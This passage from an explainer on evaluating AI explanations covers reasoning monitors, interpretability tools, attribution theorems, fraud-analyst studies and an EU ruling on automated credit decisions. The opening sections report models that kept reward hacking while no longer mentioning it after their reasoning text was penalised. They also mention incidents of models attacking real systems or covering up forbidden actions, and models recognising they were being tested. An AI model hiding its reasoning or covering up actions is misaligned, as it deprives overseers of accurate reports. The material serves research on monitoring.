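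Google also did a similar run in which it hid the reasoning from the grader, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty on the text made the model stop mentioning hacking, and Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The reasoning presumably remained readable throughout, so a readability test would not have caught the change. Google could detect it only because the solutions provided evidence of hacking that didn't depend on what the model wrote about them.

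Models also differ in how well they can control what they write while reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a benchmark of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark didn't exist yet. A model with more control could more easily leave out whatever a penalty discourages, though the benchmark doesn't show that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this.

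### From complete explanations to useful tools

If models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable, developers have a greater need for tools that read activations directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction. The team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

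Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic wants to find the causes of incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on that change, proposes measuring progress on test tasks that stand in for important safety problems in today's models.

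The new aim changes what counts as a good explanation. Omissions are a problem for anyone who wants a complete account of a network, but an explanation used to catch a model cheating can leave out almost everything else, as long as it reveals the cheating and doesn't raise too many false alarms. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, judge a tool that reads concepts from a model's middle layers by how reliably it finds the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning. To name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model would probably need to represent France before answering Paris, so a tester knows roughly what the tool should find.

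### Testing a tool that puts activations into words

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder describes activations in ordinary sentences. It consists of two language models. The first turns an activation into a text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Anthropic counts an explanation as good if the rebuilt activation is accurate, since nobody knows what the activation really encodes. The score is

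variance explained = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activation ÷ error of always guessing the average activation)

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries of text, which gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Training the models further on the score raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Rebuilding an activation from its explanation measures completeness, because it tests whether the explanation contains enough information to recover the activation. Soundness did not improve along with completeness. The explanations made false claims about the text the model was reading at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training. For one passage on Korean historical records, the explanation named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Such a mistake can even improve the score. When the researchers deleted false claims related to the topic, the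 rebuilt activations got worse by more than when they deleted unrelated false claims.

Training on this score could also have led the two models to develop a private code, with meanings that a human reader would miss. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The writing did get worse during training, which is unsurprising because the score doesn't reward good writing.

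They also tested whether the explanations describe something that affects the model's output. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the explanation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the explanation to be about a mouse, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and shifted the model's activations in the direction of the difference. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In the odd-number test, they replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the explanations, and the model gave odd numbers more often. The second result is stronger evidence because the edit did not mention odd numbers.

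Checking what a model has noticed but not written is harder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know when Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested. They couldn't observe this directly, so they compared situations where recognition should be more or less likely. The explanations mentioned testing more often in safety tests than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic.

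The researchers classified each conversation by taking explanations at 50 random points in the model's responses and flagging the conversation if any of them suggested that the model was aware of a test. A program did the grading and agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations. With 50 chances per conversation, a program that wrongly flagged 3% of explanations, independently of one another, would flag 78% of conversations. The researchers' program flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both of which were about designing tests, so false alarms must be much rarer than that in ordinary use. But 50 conversations are too few to give a precise rate.

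The tool also helped researchers find out why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The explanations suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English, so the researchers looked for faulty training data. They found English translations of foreign questions paired with answers in the original language. The explanations didn't have to be right in every detail for this purpose, because the researchers could check the idea against the data.

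In a more systematic test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents with the tool found the cause of the misbehavior more often than agents using other methods, and could find it without seeing the model's training data. This is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded evaluation, except that another language model used the explanations.

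Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise people to read the explanations for general themes rather than trust individual details, give more weight to claims that recur over several words, and confirm important findings by another method. Their evidence for the first two rules comes from claims about the input text, which anyone can check. It is unknown whether the rules work equally well for claims about a model's hidden reasoning. Lindsey writes that tools of this kind now underlie some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its deployed models, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

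## How the intended use decides which explanation is best

Anthropic's researchers could tolerate mistakes in their tool's explanations because they used the explanations to find leads, which they then checked against the training data. A refused loan applicant can't check the explanation and probably wants one fact. Markus and colleagues argue that the reason for wanting an explanation determines which of its properties matter most, and therefore which kind of explanation a developer should choose.

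### Three reasons for wanting an explanation

One use of an explanation is to check the model for faults that its accuracy score doesn't reveal, such as unfairness or failure on new kinds of data. Markus and colleagues give the example of a readable model that Caruana and colleagues built to predict the risk of dying from pneumonia. The researchers could see that the model wrongly treated asthma as lowering the risk, and they corrected it. An explanation can expose a fault like this, but it can't guarantee that the model has no others.

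People also need explanations they can give to others. Doctors have to justify their decisions to colleagues and patients, and banks have to answer their customers. Scientists may have a third reason to want explanations, to learn something new. A model that predicts well may have picked up a pattern nobody knew about, and explaining it could suggest a new drug or a clinical trial.

Explanations take time to design and to read, and Markus and colleagues think an explanation may not be worth that time if a model has little effect on anyone or has already proved reliable.

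How an explanation will be used also affects which mistakes are acceptable. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant with a scientist who studies how proteins interact. A list of changes for the applicant should be short, and every item has to work. The scientist can rule out false leads but doesn't want to miss a real one, and will read a longer explanation to avoid that. A metric that penalised false leads and omissions equally would suit neither.

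### The three-step guide

Markus and colleagues turn their argument into three questions for developers:

1. How important is explanation compared with accuracy? If it is unimportant, use the most accurate model and leave it unexplained. If it is essential, build a readable model. If it is somewhat important, go on to the next question.
2. Does a complex model perform better than a readable one? If not, use the readable one. If it does, use the complex model with a post-hoc explanation.
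3. Does fidelity or interpretability matter more? Fidelity matters more for checking a model or discovering something, so use a model-based explanation. Interpretability matters more for dealing with people, so use attributions or examples.

The guide leaves the choice between global and local explanations to the developer, and it is presented as a proposal that needs to be evaluated and perhaps refined in practice.

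The second question is the most useful, because a developer can answer it by training both kinds of model and comparing them. The advice under the third is weaker, because it relies on properties that Markus and colleagues assign to explanation types by definition. They recommend model-based explanations for fidelity because these are always complete, meaning that they give an output for every input. But an explanation can be complete in this sense and still give wrong outputs, as the rule "refuse everyone" would. They recommend attributions and examples for dealing with people because these are short. But in the loan example, the full approval rule is about as short as the attributions, since it has three conditions and they consist of three numbers.

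The classes also overlap. Markus and colleagues classify LIME as model-based, yet their examples of attributions in health care include two uses of LIME. One team used it to check that a model for diagnosing early puberty relied on the same hormone measurements as doctors. Another used it to look for genotypes that raise or lower the risk of autism. It is therefore unclear whether the guide recommends LIME for explaining a decision to a patient.

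### One refusal and three people who ask about it

The refused applicant with steady income, savings and a missed payment might want the bank's decision explained, and so might other people. An auditor might want to know whom the bank approves and refuses. A developer might want to know how the features combine, including the two extra points for having both income and savings.

The table shows how well five explanations meet these needs. For the applicant, it records whether the explanation shows what would have led to approval. For the auditor, it counts how many of the eight possible decisions a reader can work out from the explanation, and for the developer, how many of the eight scores. This reader knows that the bank requires 6 points and treats each Shapley value as a fixed number of points.

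| Explanation | Applicant | Auditor | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the missed payment, your score would be 8 instead of 5 and we would approve the loan | yes | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Shapley values: income +5, savings +3, missed payment −3 | after a calculation | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| We refuse anyone with a missed payment | no | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| We approve people with steady income, savings and no missed payment, and refuse the rest | yes | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
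| The full formula | after a calculation | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The Shapley values rank income first, which doesn't help an applicant who already has a steady income. The applicant could still take away the −3, get 8 and conclude that the missed payment decided the outcome. This works here because the missed payment doesn't interact with anything else. The same calculation for savings would give the wrong score. Higgs and colleagues make a similar point about weather and climate models, where a method can be mathematically valid but only partly relevant to a particular group of users.

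The counterfactual immediately gives the applicant the fact that decided the application, but how much this helps depends on what the applicant wants to do. The applicant knows what to dispute if the bank's record is wrong, but if it is right, the applicant can't go back and make the payment, and no other change would lead to approval.

An auditor can work out every decision from the approval rule, but not whether the bank gives more weight to income than to savings. The rule does not help the developer either, because it does not show the interaction, and neither do the Shapley values.

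The guide doesn't separate these cases well. It recommends attributions or examples for dealing with the applicant, but these include both the counterfactual and the list headed by income. It recommends a model-based explanation for the developer, but this could be either the formula or the rule that conceals the interaction. The exact question seems to matter more than the class of explanation.

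The formula works well for all three people only because the model is tiny. If a bank's model used hundreds of features, no single explanation could serve the auditor and still be short enough for the applicant.

### Why an attribution may say nothing about a change

People often use attributions to predict how a model's output would change if an input changed. If income has a large positive attribution, they expect more income to raise the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that for many models this kind of inference is no more reliable than guessing.

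Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties, both of which SHAP and Integrated Gradients have:

- Completeness, in the sense used for attributions, means that the values add up to the model's output for the case minus its average output over the baseline.
- Linearity means that if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

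The theorem also requires that the feature can vary continuously around the case and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. The model must come from a class rich enough to include functions made of straight pieces joined together. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

The user wants to tell two behaviours apart within the range, such as a score that rises with income and one that falls. For any way of deciding from the attributions alone,

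specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Here specificity is the probability that the user recognises a rising score, and sensitivity is the probability that the user recognises a falling one, each for the model on which the user does worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which reaches the limit.

The proof works by changing a model far from the applicant, which can give the attribution any chosen value without changing what the model does nearby. For example, suppose two models score people on income alone, with straight lines between the points below. The applicant earns £30,000, and the baseline is a single customer who earns £50,000.

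| Income | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| £25,000 | 5 | 15 |
| £30,000 (applicant) | 10 | 10 |
| £35,000 | 15 | 5 |
| £50,000 (baseline) | 6 | 6 |

Income gets an attribution of 10 − 6 = 4 in both models, but an extra £5,000 would raise the applicant's score by five points in model A and lower it by five in model B. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell which model the bank uses.

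These are strange models for a bank, and the theorem only rules out a guarantee that holds for every model in the class, so attributions might still work on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They checked whether attributions showed if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if changing that feature would make the output vary more than changing 80% of the other features would. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the case being explained, such as gradients, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

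Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues inferred from Shapley values close to zero that certain entry criteria had no effect on survival. That conclusion may be true, but the values don't guarantee it.

The theorem doesn't cover the toy loan model because the model's features are yes or no. It also doesn't apply to linear models, since most attribution methods describe them correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues say a similar result would hold for features with more than a few distinct values.

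### Best in one neighbourhood, worse in another

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular methods, including versions of LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, all approximate the model being explained with a simple model in some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure error.

From this they derived what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve:

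d = minimum, over all simple models, of (the model's largest error on any input)

However accurate an explanation is in its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least d. By the definition of d, every simple model has an error of at least d on some input, so its largest error is at least d in any neighbourhood that contains that input.

For the loan score, let the simple models be those that add up fixed points. The best of them, 5I + 3S − 3M − 0.5, is off by half a point for every applicant, so d is 0.5. The Shapley values, added up from zero, are exact for applicants who have both income and savings or neither, and one point off for everyone else. The removal values, read as changes from the refused applicant's score of 5, are exact for six of the eight applicants but two points off for the two who have neither income nor savings. The better attribution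 therefore depends on which applicants the reader wants to know about.

The theorem rules out less than its name suggests. Half a point is a small error on this scale. If the task model is one of the simple models, d is zero and a single explanation can be right everywhere. Once the neighbourhood and the measure of error are fixed, the best explanation is the simple model with the least error in that neighbourhood.

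The intended use should determine the neighbourhood, meaning the range of inputs over which a simple model approximates the original. In Han and colleagues' experiments on life expectancy and home-equity loans, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were among the methods that did best when the test replaced features with zero. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, a smoothed version of them, did best when the test added random noise. A loan applicant who wonders what would have happened without a missed payment is asking about setting a feature to zero, while one who expects a small pay rise is asking about a small change and may need a different method. The user also has to decide what counts as a simple model, which Han and colleagues leave to research with people.

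### What one counterfactual leaves open

Counterfactuals are not attributions, so the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to them. But according to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), counterfactuals have a similar limit. The paper's test starts with all the models the user considers possible and keeps those that give the known output for the case. An explanation is informative if it narrows down what the remaining models could predict for other cases.

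By this test, most counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any continuous function. An applicant who learns that the bank would have lent to them on an income of £45,000 learns only the decision at that income. The bank might still refuse them at £46,000. A counterfactual is informative if it is certain to be the smallest change that would alter the decision, because anyone who differs from the applicant by less than that must get the same decision as the applicant. In practice, search programs look for a small change but don't guarantee that it is the smallest.

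For decision trees, Shapley values pass the test only if the tree's depth has a known limit. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, since the negative results hold for any finite number of them.

Günther and colleagues suggest telling people something about how complex the model is along with the explanation. For example, if the bank promised that extra income never counts against an applicant, the £45,000 counterfactual would also apply to every higher income, all else equal.

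Günther and colleagues' standard is strict because it counts only what a person can conclude with certainty. Most people would sensibly assume that a bank doesn't approve £45,000 and refuse £46,000, and they would usually be right. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data or finding errors in code, where a false lead does little harm. They are more concerned about decisions where people need to rely on their conclusions.

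### Asking the model directly

These results don't prevent anyone from finding out what a particular model does. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model enough times to answer it.

This takes very little work for the toy loan model. To find out whether a single change would have led to approval, the bank runs the applicant's case three times, changing one feature each time, and gets scores of −1, 1 and 8. The developer can find the interaction between income and savings from the scores of four applicants with no missed payment. The score is 8 with both income and savings, 4 with income alone, 2 with savings alone and 0 with neither, so the interaction is 8 − 4 − 2 + 0 = 2. The auditor needs all eight runs.

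As a model gains features, the applicant, developer and auditor need increasingly different numbers of runs. With 30 yes/no features, answering the applicant's question takes 30 runs. The developer can check every pair of features around one case with 466 runs. The auditor would need more than a billion, so an auditor of a large model has to settle for a sample or an approximate rule.

Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how many runs it takes to find out whether a model responds to a continuous feature. If the response is at least ε somewhere within a range δ, and the output never changes faster than L times the change in the feature, then

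chance of detecting the response = 1 − (1 − 2ε ÷ Lδ)ⁿ

where n is the number of runs. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs detect the response 92% of the time. The number rises steeply when several features vary together. For ten features, about 20,000 runs give a chance of over 90%. The test never raises a false alarm.

This approach needs someone who can run the model and who has a question precise enough to test. Applicants usually can't run the model, and their question is usually just "why?". Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) argue in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* that different groups mean different things by that word, so the bank has to work out what its applicants want to know before it can calculate the answer.

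### Does a useful explanation have to be true?

Some philosophers think that an explanation can be judged only against a purpose. Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, treats explanations as means to an end, so one has to specify what needs explaining, to whom and why before choosing a method. Knowing the reader is not enough, because a loan applicant interested in machine learning might ask both why the bank refused the loan and how its system works, and these questions need different answers. Buchholz groups this account with other work that stresses such practical considerations, including papers by Nyrup and Robinson and by Páez.

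The idea that the best explanation depends on its use explains why researchers recommend such different methods, but it gives no way to judge the goals themselves. If a bank only wants to be trusted, a misleading explanation like Lakkaraju and Bastani's for a bail model would work very well, since theirs made experts far more likely to trust the model. To say what is wrong with such an explanation, we have to add a requirement about truth or about which goals are acceptable.

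Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues for relaxing the traditional requirement in philosophy of science that everything in an explanation must be true. Páez thinks that explanations of opaque models usually can't meet this standard and should aim for understanding instead. Scientists gain understanding from idealised models that are literally false, and a simplified model of a neural network could provide understanding in the same way. Páez also mentions a moderate position that requires only the central claims to be true. Sovrano and colleagues also separate truth from explanatory quality, and note that science has had high-quality explanations that were wrong.

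Rudin takes the other side, objecting that people can't tell where an unfaithful explanation is wrong. So do Jacovi and Goldberg, who judge fidelity separately from usefulness but propose measuring fidelity by degrees instead of demanding perfection.

Separating soundness from completeness resolves part of the disagreement. The loan counterfactual leaves out nearly everything about the model, but it is true, and the bank can confirm it by running the model once. Páez's argument that truth is out of reach applies to a full account of how a large network produced its output, not to a short claim that anyone with the model can check. A sound but simplified explanation for the applicant can therefore satisfy both sides.

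Other simplifications are false unless qualified. The formula 5I + 3S − 3M − 0.5 gives the wrong score for all eight applicants, although it gets every decision right. Páez could call it a useful idealisation, while Rudin could object that it misdescribes the model. The bank can resolve this disagreement by adding "to within half a point", which makes the claim true.

But the bank knows the size of the error only because it can check all eight cases. For a large model, it could at best report that the explanation agrees with the model on, for example, 90% of a sample. An engineer looking for leads can still use such an explanation, but an applicant can't tell whether it is right about their own case. Rudin's objection therefore still holds for applicants.

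A true explanation can also mislead by leaving out a fact the reader needs to plan what to do next. "We refuse anyone with a missed payment" is true of the loan model. But someone with steady income, no savings and a missed payment might read it, wait until the missed payment no longer counted, apply again and still be refused, with a score of 4. The bank didn't tell this person that their score would be too low even without the missed payment.

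The best way to combine the two positions is probably to require that the conclusions readers draw for their purpose be true of the model. The purpose then determines which claims are central and so must be faithful to the model. To apply this standard, the bank would have to show its letter to some applicants, ask what they would now do differently, and run the model with those changes.

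## What tests in particular uses have found

Showing a letter to real applicants and checking what they conclude from it would be an application-grounded evaluation. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) found only a handful of such evaluations, and thought that flaws in the design of these studies limited the conclusions. They want a test to use real data, users and tasks, and to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the model's prediction. Their own experiment on payment fraud comes closest to meeting these conditions.

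### Finding faults in a model

A neural network can give the right answers for a bad reason. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a network that used the type of scanner to help detect hip fractures. To be useful here, an explanation has to reveal an irrelevant cue that an engineer isn't looking for, without raising false alarms about sound models.

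The researchers built models with faults they knew about. They took X-rays of children's hands, which doctors use to estimate bone age, and pasted a hospital's tag onto the images from children who had not reached puberty. A model trained on these images learned to rely on the tag. Other models learned to rely on a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and the researchers also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They confirmed each fault by adding the cue to new images:

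reliance = images that switch to the cue's class when the cue is added ÷ all images tested

The test images had no cue, and the model had put them in some other class. A model counted as faulty if its reliance was above 0.85, and as sound if its reliance was below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

The ideal heatmap for a faulty model marks only the tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared real heatmaps with this ideal using a measure of visual similarity, which is 1 for identical images. They treated 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. All the images in the table had the tag.

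| Heatmap method | Hands, model uses tag | Hands, model ignores tag | Dogs, model uses tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided Backprop, another gradient-based method, was the best at marking a tag that the model relied on, but it also marked the tag most strongly when the model did not use it. For dogs, plain gradients matched the ideal better when the model did not use the tag than when it did. An engineer needs a large difference between the two cases, and for dogs no method had a difference above 0.07. All four methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

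Adebayo and colleagues also tested images without the tag, which might be all that an unsuspecting engineer has. On hand X-rays, the heatmaps from the faulty and sound models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for Guided Backprop. They conclude that the heatmaps would not reveal the fault. Their numbers support this less clearly than they suggest, because by their own rule of thumb a similarity below 0.4 is weak, so most of the heatmaps did differ. But an engineer usually has no second model for comparison, and two sound models might also produce different heatmaps.

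Another method, TCAV, measures how much an output depends on a concept that the user defines. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it missed the blur. It was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps. When the researchers tested only ordinary medical concepts, TCAV's results for the faulty and sound models did not differ significantly. Rankings of influential training images had a similar limitation, since they pointed to the tag only if the engineer chose a tagged X-ray to explain.

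So these methods work best when the engineer already suspects the cue, and in that case the engineer may not need them. An engineer who suspects the tag can paste it onto a hundred images and count how many outputs change, which is how the researchers confirmed the faults. An explanation would be more useful for a suspected cue that is hard to add or remove, such as the type of scanner.

The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a model before. The researchers told some participants that the classifier might rely on irrelevant cues. The table shows the median answers.

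| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Faulty model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV's results rejected the faulty model. Among people who had not been warned, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues count this as a failure because none of them clearly rejected the model. That seems a little harsh, since an engineer who hesitates may investigate further, though a hospital could not rely on that.

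*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation method. The AI agents that investigated Anthropic's deliberately misbehaving model also had some success with explanations, but their task was to find a fault, and an engineer about to release a model may not expect one.

### Reviewing suspected fraud

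An online retailer's fraud model gives every payment a risk score. The system automatically approves low-risk payments and rejects high-risk ones, and professional analysts review most of the uncertain cases. A good explanation would help them make better decisions, or equally good ones faster.

Jesus and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested this with three analysts. The analysts first saw only the payment data, then the model's score as well, and finally an explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method for models made of decision trees. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest attributions, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it.

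The score made the analysts faster but lowered their accuracy from 62% to 51%. With explanations, accuracy recovered to between 57% and 60%, but this was not a statistically significant improvement over the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described the gain as significant, which the original results don't support.

The features the analysts saw depended heavily on the explanation method. LIME used 34 of the model's 111 features across all its explanations, while TreeInterpreter used 107. For the same payment, the six features from LIME and the six from TreeInterpreter overlapped by an average of 23.5%.

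Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and made it more realistic. They lowered the share of fraudulent payments from half to 15%, the rate in the retailer's real review queue, and let the analysts pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as analysts can at work. They also increased the number of payments to 500 for each condition and added two kinds of fake explanation, one with randomly chosen features and one with features that could not matter, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

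They also replaced accuracy as the main measure:

revenue lost = losses from wrong decisions ÷ revenue if every decision were right

Under the study's assumptions, approving a legitimate $100 order is worth $400, because a satisfied customer will probably return. Wrongly blocking the order loses $80 of that value on average, and approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, first experiment | Accuracy, second | Time per payment, second | Revenue lost, second |
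|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data | 62% | 77% | 79 s | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51% | 82% | 51 s | 8.9% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 60% | 82% | 67 s | 9.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 81% | 66 s | 10.0% |
| Data, score and LIME | 59% | 83% | 58 s | 11.6% |
| Data, score and random features | not tested | 83% | 56 s | 9.0% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | not tested | 81% | 62 s | 9.7% |

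This time the score improved accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. SHAP and TreeInterpreter explanations made the analysts significantly slower than they were with the score alone, without significantly changing their accuracy or the revenue lost. Fake explanations did about as well as real ones.

LIME had the highest accuracy and also the highest loss of revenue. The differences were not significant, but they show why accuracy is a poor measure for this task. Someone who approved every payment would be right about 85% of the time, which is more accurate than any condition in the table. If all payments were the same size, that person would lose about 13% of the possible revenue.

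About 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved per payment came from fewer referrals to senior colleagues. The referral rate fell from 5.9% to 2.2%, and the researchers added 600 seconds for each referral. A retailer whose senior analysts work faster would therefore save less time.

The analysts' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to their value. They were sure of their decisions 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% with LIME. Practice may explain some of the increase, because they always saw the explanations after the other conditions. They rated the fake explanations much lower than the real ones, but this didn't affect how well they worked. In the first experiment, LIME had been their least favourite method.

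The researchers changed several parts of the experiment at once, so it is hard to say which change reversed the effect of the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the unrealistic fraud rate misled the analysts in the first experiment. People used to finding little fraud would approve too many payments if half were fraudulent.

The second experiment also doesn't rule out that explanations do some harm or some good in this work, because each condition had only about 75 fraudulent payments, at a fraud rate of 15%. The analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone and 38% with SHAP, a difference of about eight payments. In interviews afterwards, the analysts said the explanations had helped them decide where to look, but they wanted more context, such as how the highlighted features related to past decisions.

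### Medical decisions

Anaesthesiologists have to notice early when a patient's blood oxygen is about to fall during surgery. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe an experiment by Scott Lundberg, one of the inventors of SHAP, and his colleagues, in which five anaesthesiologists judged this risk from recorded data from past operations. They did so with and without a system that showed both a prediction and a SHAP explanation, and the results suggested that the system could improve their decisions.

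But the doctors never saw the prediction without the explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation helped. In the fraud experiment, accuracy rose from 77% with only the payment data to 82% with the full SHAP display, but the score alone had the same effect. If Amarasinghe and colleagues hadn't tested the score alone, they might have wrongly credited SHAP with the improvement.

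A trial that could settle the question would compare doctors working with no AI, with a prediction alone, with a prediction and a real explanation, and with a prediction and a fake explanation. It would also need enough cases where the model was wrong, since a doctor gains little from an explanation that only supports correct predictions. It would need to weigh errors by their consequences, as the fraud experiment did, because missing a dangerous fall in oxygen is worse than a false alarm.

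High ratings from clinicians, like those for XstrAI's explanations, can't replace a trial of whether explanations improve decisions. In one test, fraud analysts became more confident when they were given explanations, but their decisions did not improve.

### How much detail finance staff want

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2025), Evite, Svetlova and Bucur interviewed 20 people who work with AI in finance, including developers, managers and analysts at banks and software companies. The amount of detail they wanted depended on their role. One, who certifies AI systems, said that a customer at the end of the process might need only "no, because your balance is too low". Developers and auditors who trace the decision back through earlier steps need increasingly technical explanations.

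A developer at one bank said the business team did not understand SHAP charts because they were used to the coefficients of simpler statistical models. The developer had to translate the charts by hand, sorting the features into those with a linear, an inverse or a more complex effect. Evite and colleagues note that another study found, by contrast, that SHAP explanations increased finance managers' trust. Both results can be true, because people can trust a chart they don't understand.

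Some interviewees now use language models to turn Shapley values into ordinary sentences. This makes the explanation easier to read but adds a step that can introduce mistakes. One interviewee warned that the text may have little to do with the model's input and that people have to keep checking it manually.

How long users can wait also affects which explanations are useful. Staff who investigate financial crime may have one to three days to close a case, and customer service staff much less. One project manager said nobody would use a tool that took an hour to respond, but another, who worked on systems still in development, was happy to leave a job running overnight. One developer said that finding counterfactuals for a large model requires "a very expensive search".

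These interviews recorded what people said they needed but did not test what they understood. Most of the interviewees worked for European institutions, and the study left out bank customers. The study is good evidence that one format will not suit every role, but weaker evidence about which format suits each role.

### Contesting a decision

A customer who wants to challenge an automated decision has to know which facts the company used and how they affected the result. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good. This explanation was easy to understand, but it apparently did not describe the assessment that led to the refusal.

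An expert appointed by the Austrian court said the company should disclose the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert said it should also supply a list of other people's scores so that she could check the calculation. The court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required.

The Court's ruling of 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22 interprets Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. That article entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court held that this is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. Article 12 requires the explanation to be concise, transparent, intelligible, easily accessible and in plain language.

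The Court reasoned that the right exists so that people can understand the reasons for an automated decision well enough to express their view of it and contest it, as the GDPR allows. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the computation is concise and intelligible enough for this. A company also can't avoid the duty to explain by pointing out that its system is complicated.

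The judgment suggests that it may be enough to tell the customer how far the result would have changed with different personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), repeats this suggestion. Such an explanation closely resembles a counterfactual, like the toy bank's sentence about the missed payment.

That sentence alone might not satisfy the Court, which also wants people to understand which of their data the company used, because it would not tell the applicant that the bank had considered income and savings. The bank could fix this by adding that the score would have been 1 without savings and −1 without steady income, and the letter would still be short.

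The Court requires both what Markus and colleagues call fidelity and what they call interpretability. Because of the words "actually applied", an explanation can't be false, even if it is easy to read. It must also be "concise" and "intelligible", so accuracy alone is not enough. The Court did not set a score or threshold for either requirement, and it did not discuss attributions. But a company would struggle to argue that a SHAP chart is intelligible to its customers if its own business team can't read it.

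Companies sometimes refuse to explain a decision because the details are a trade secret. The Court held that in such cases they must give the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. This is sensible because an expert can check the formula for accuracy, and the customer can get a short explanation that someone else has checked.

### The AI Act and NIST's principles

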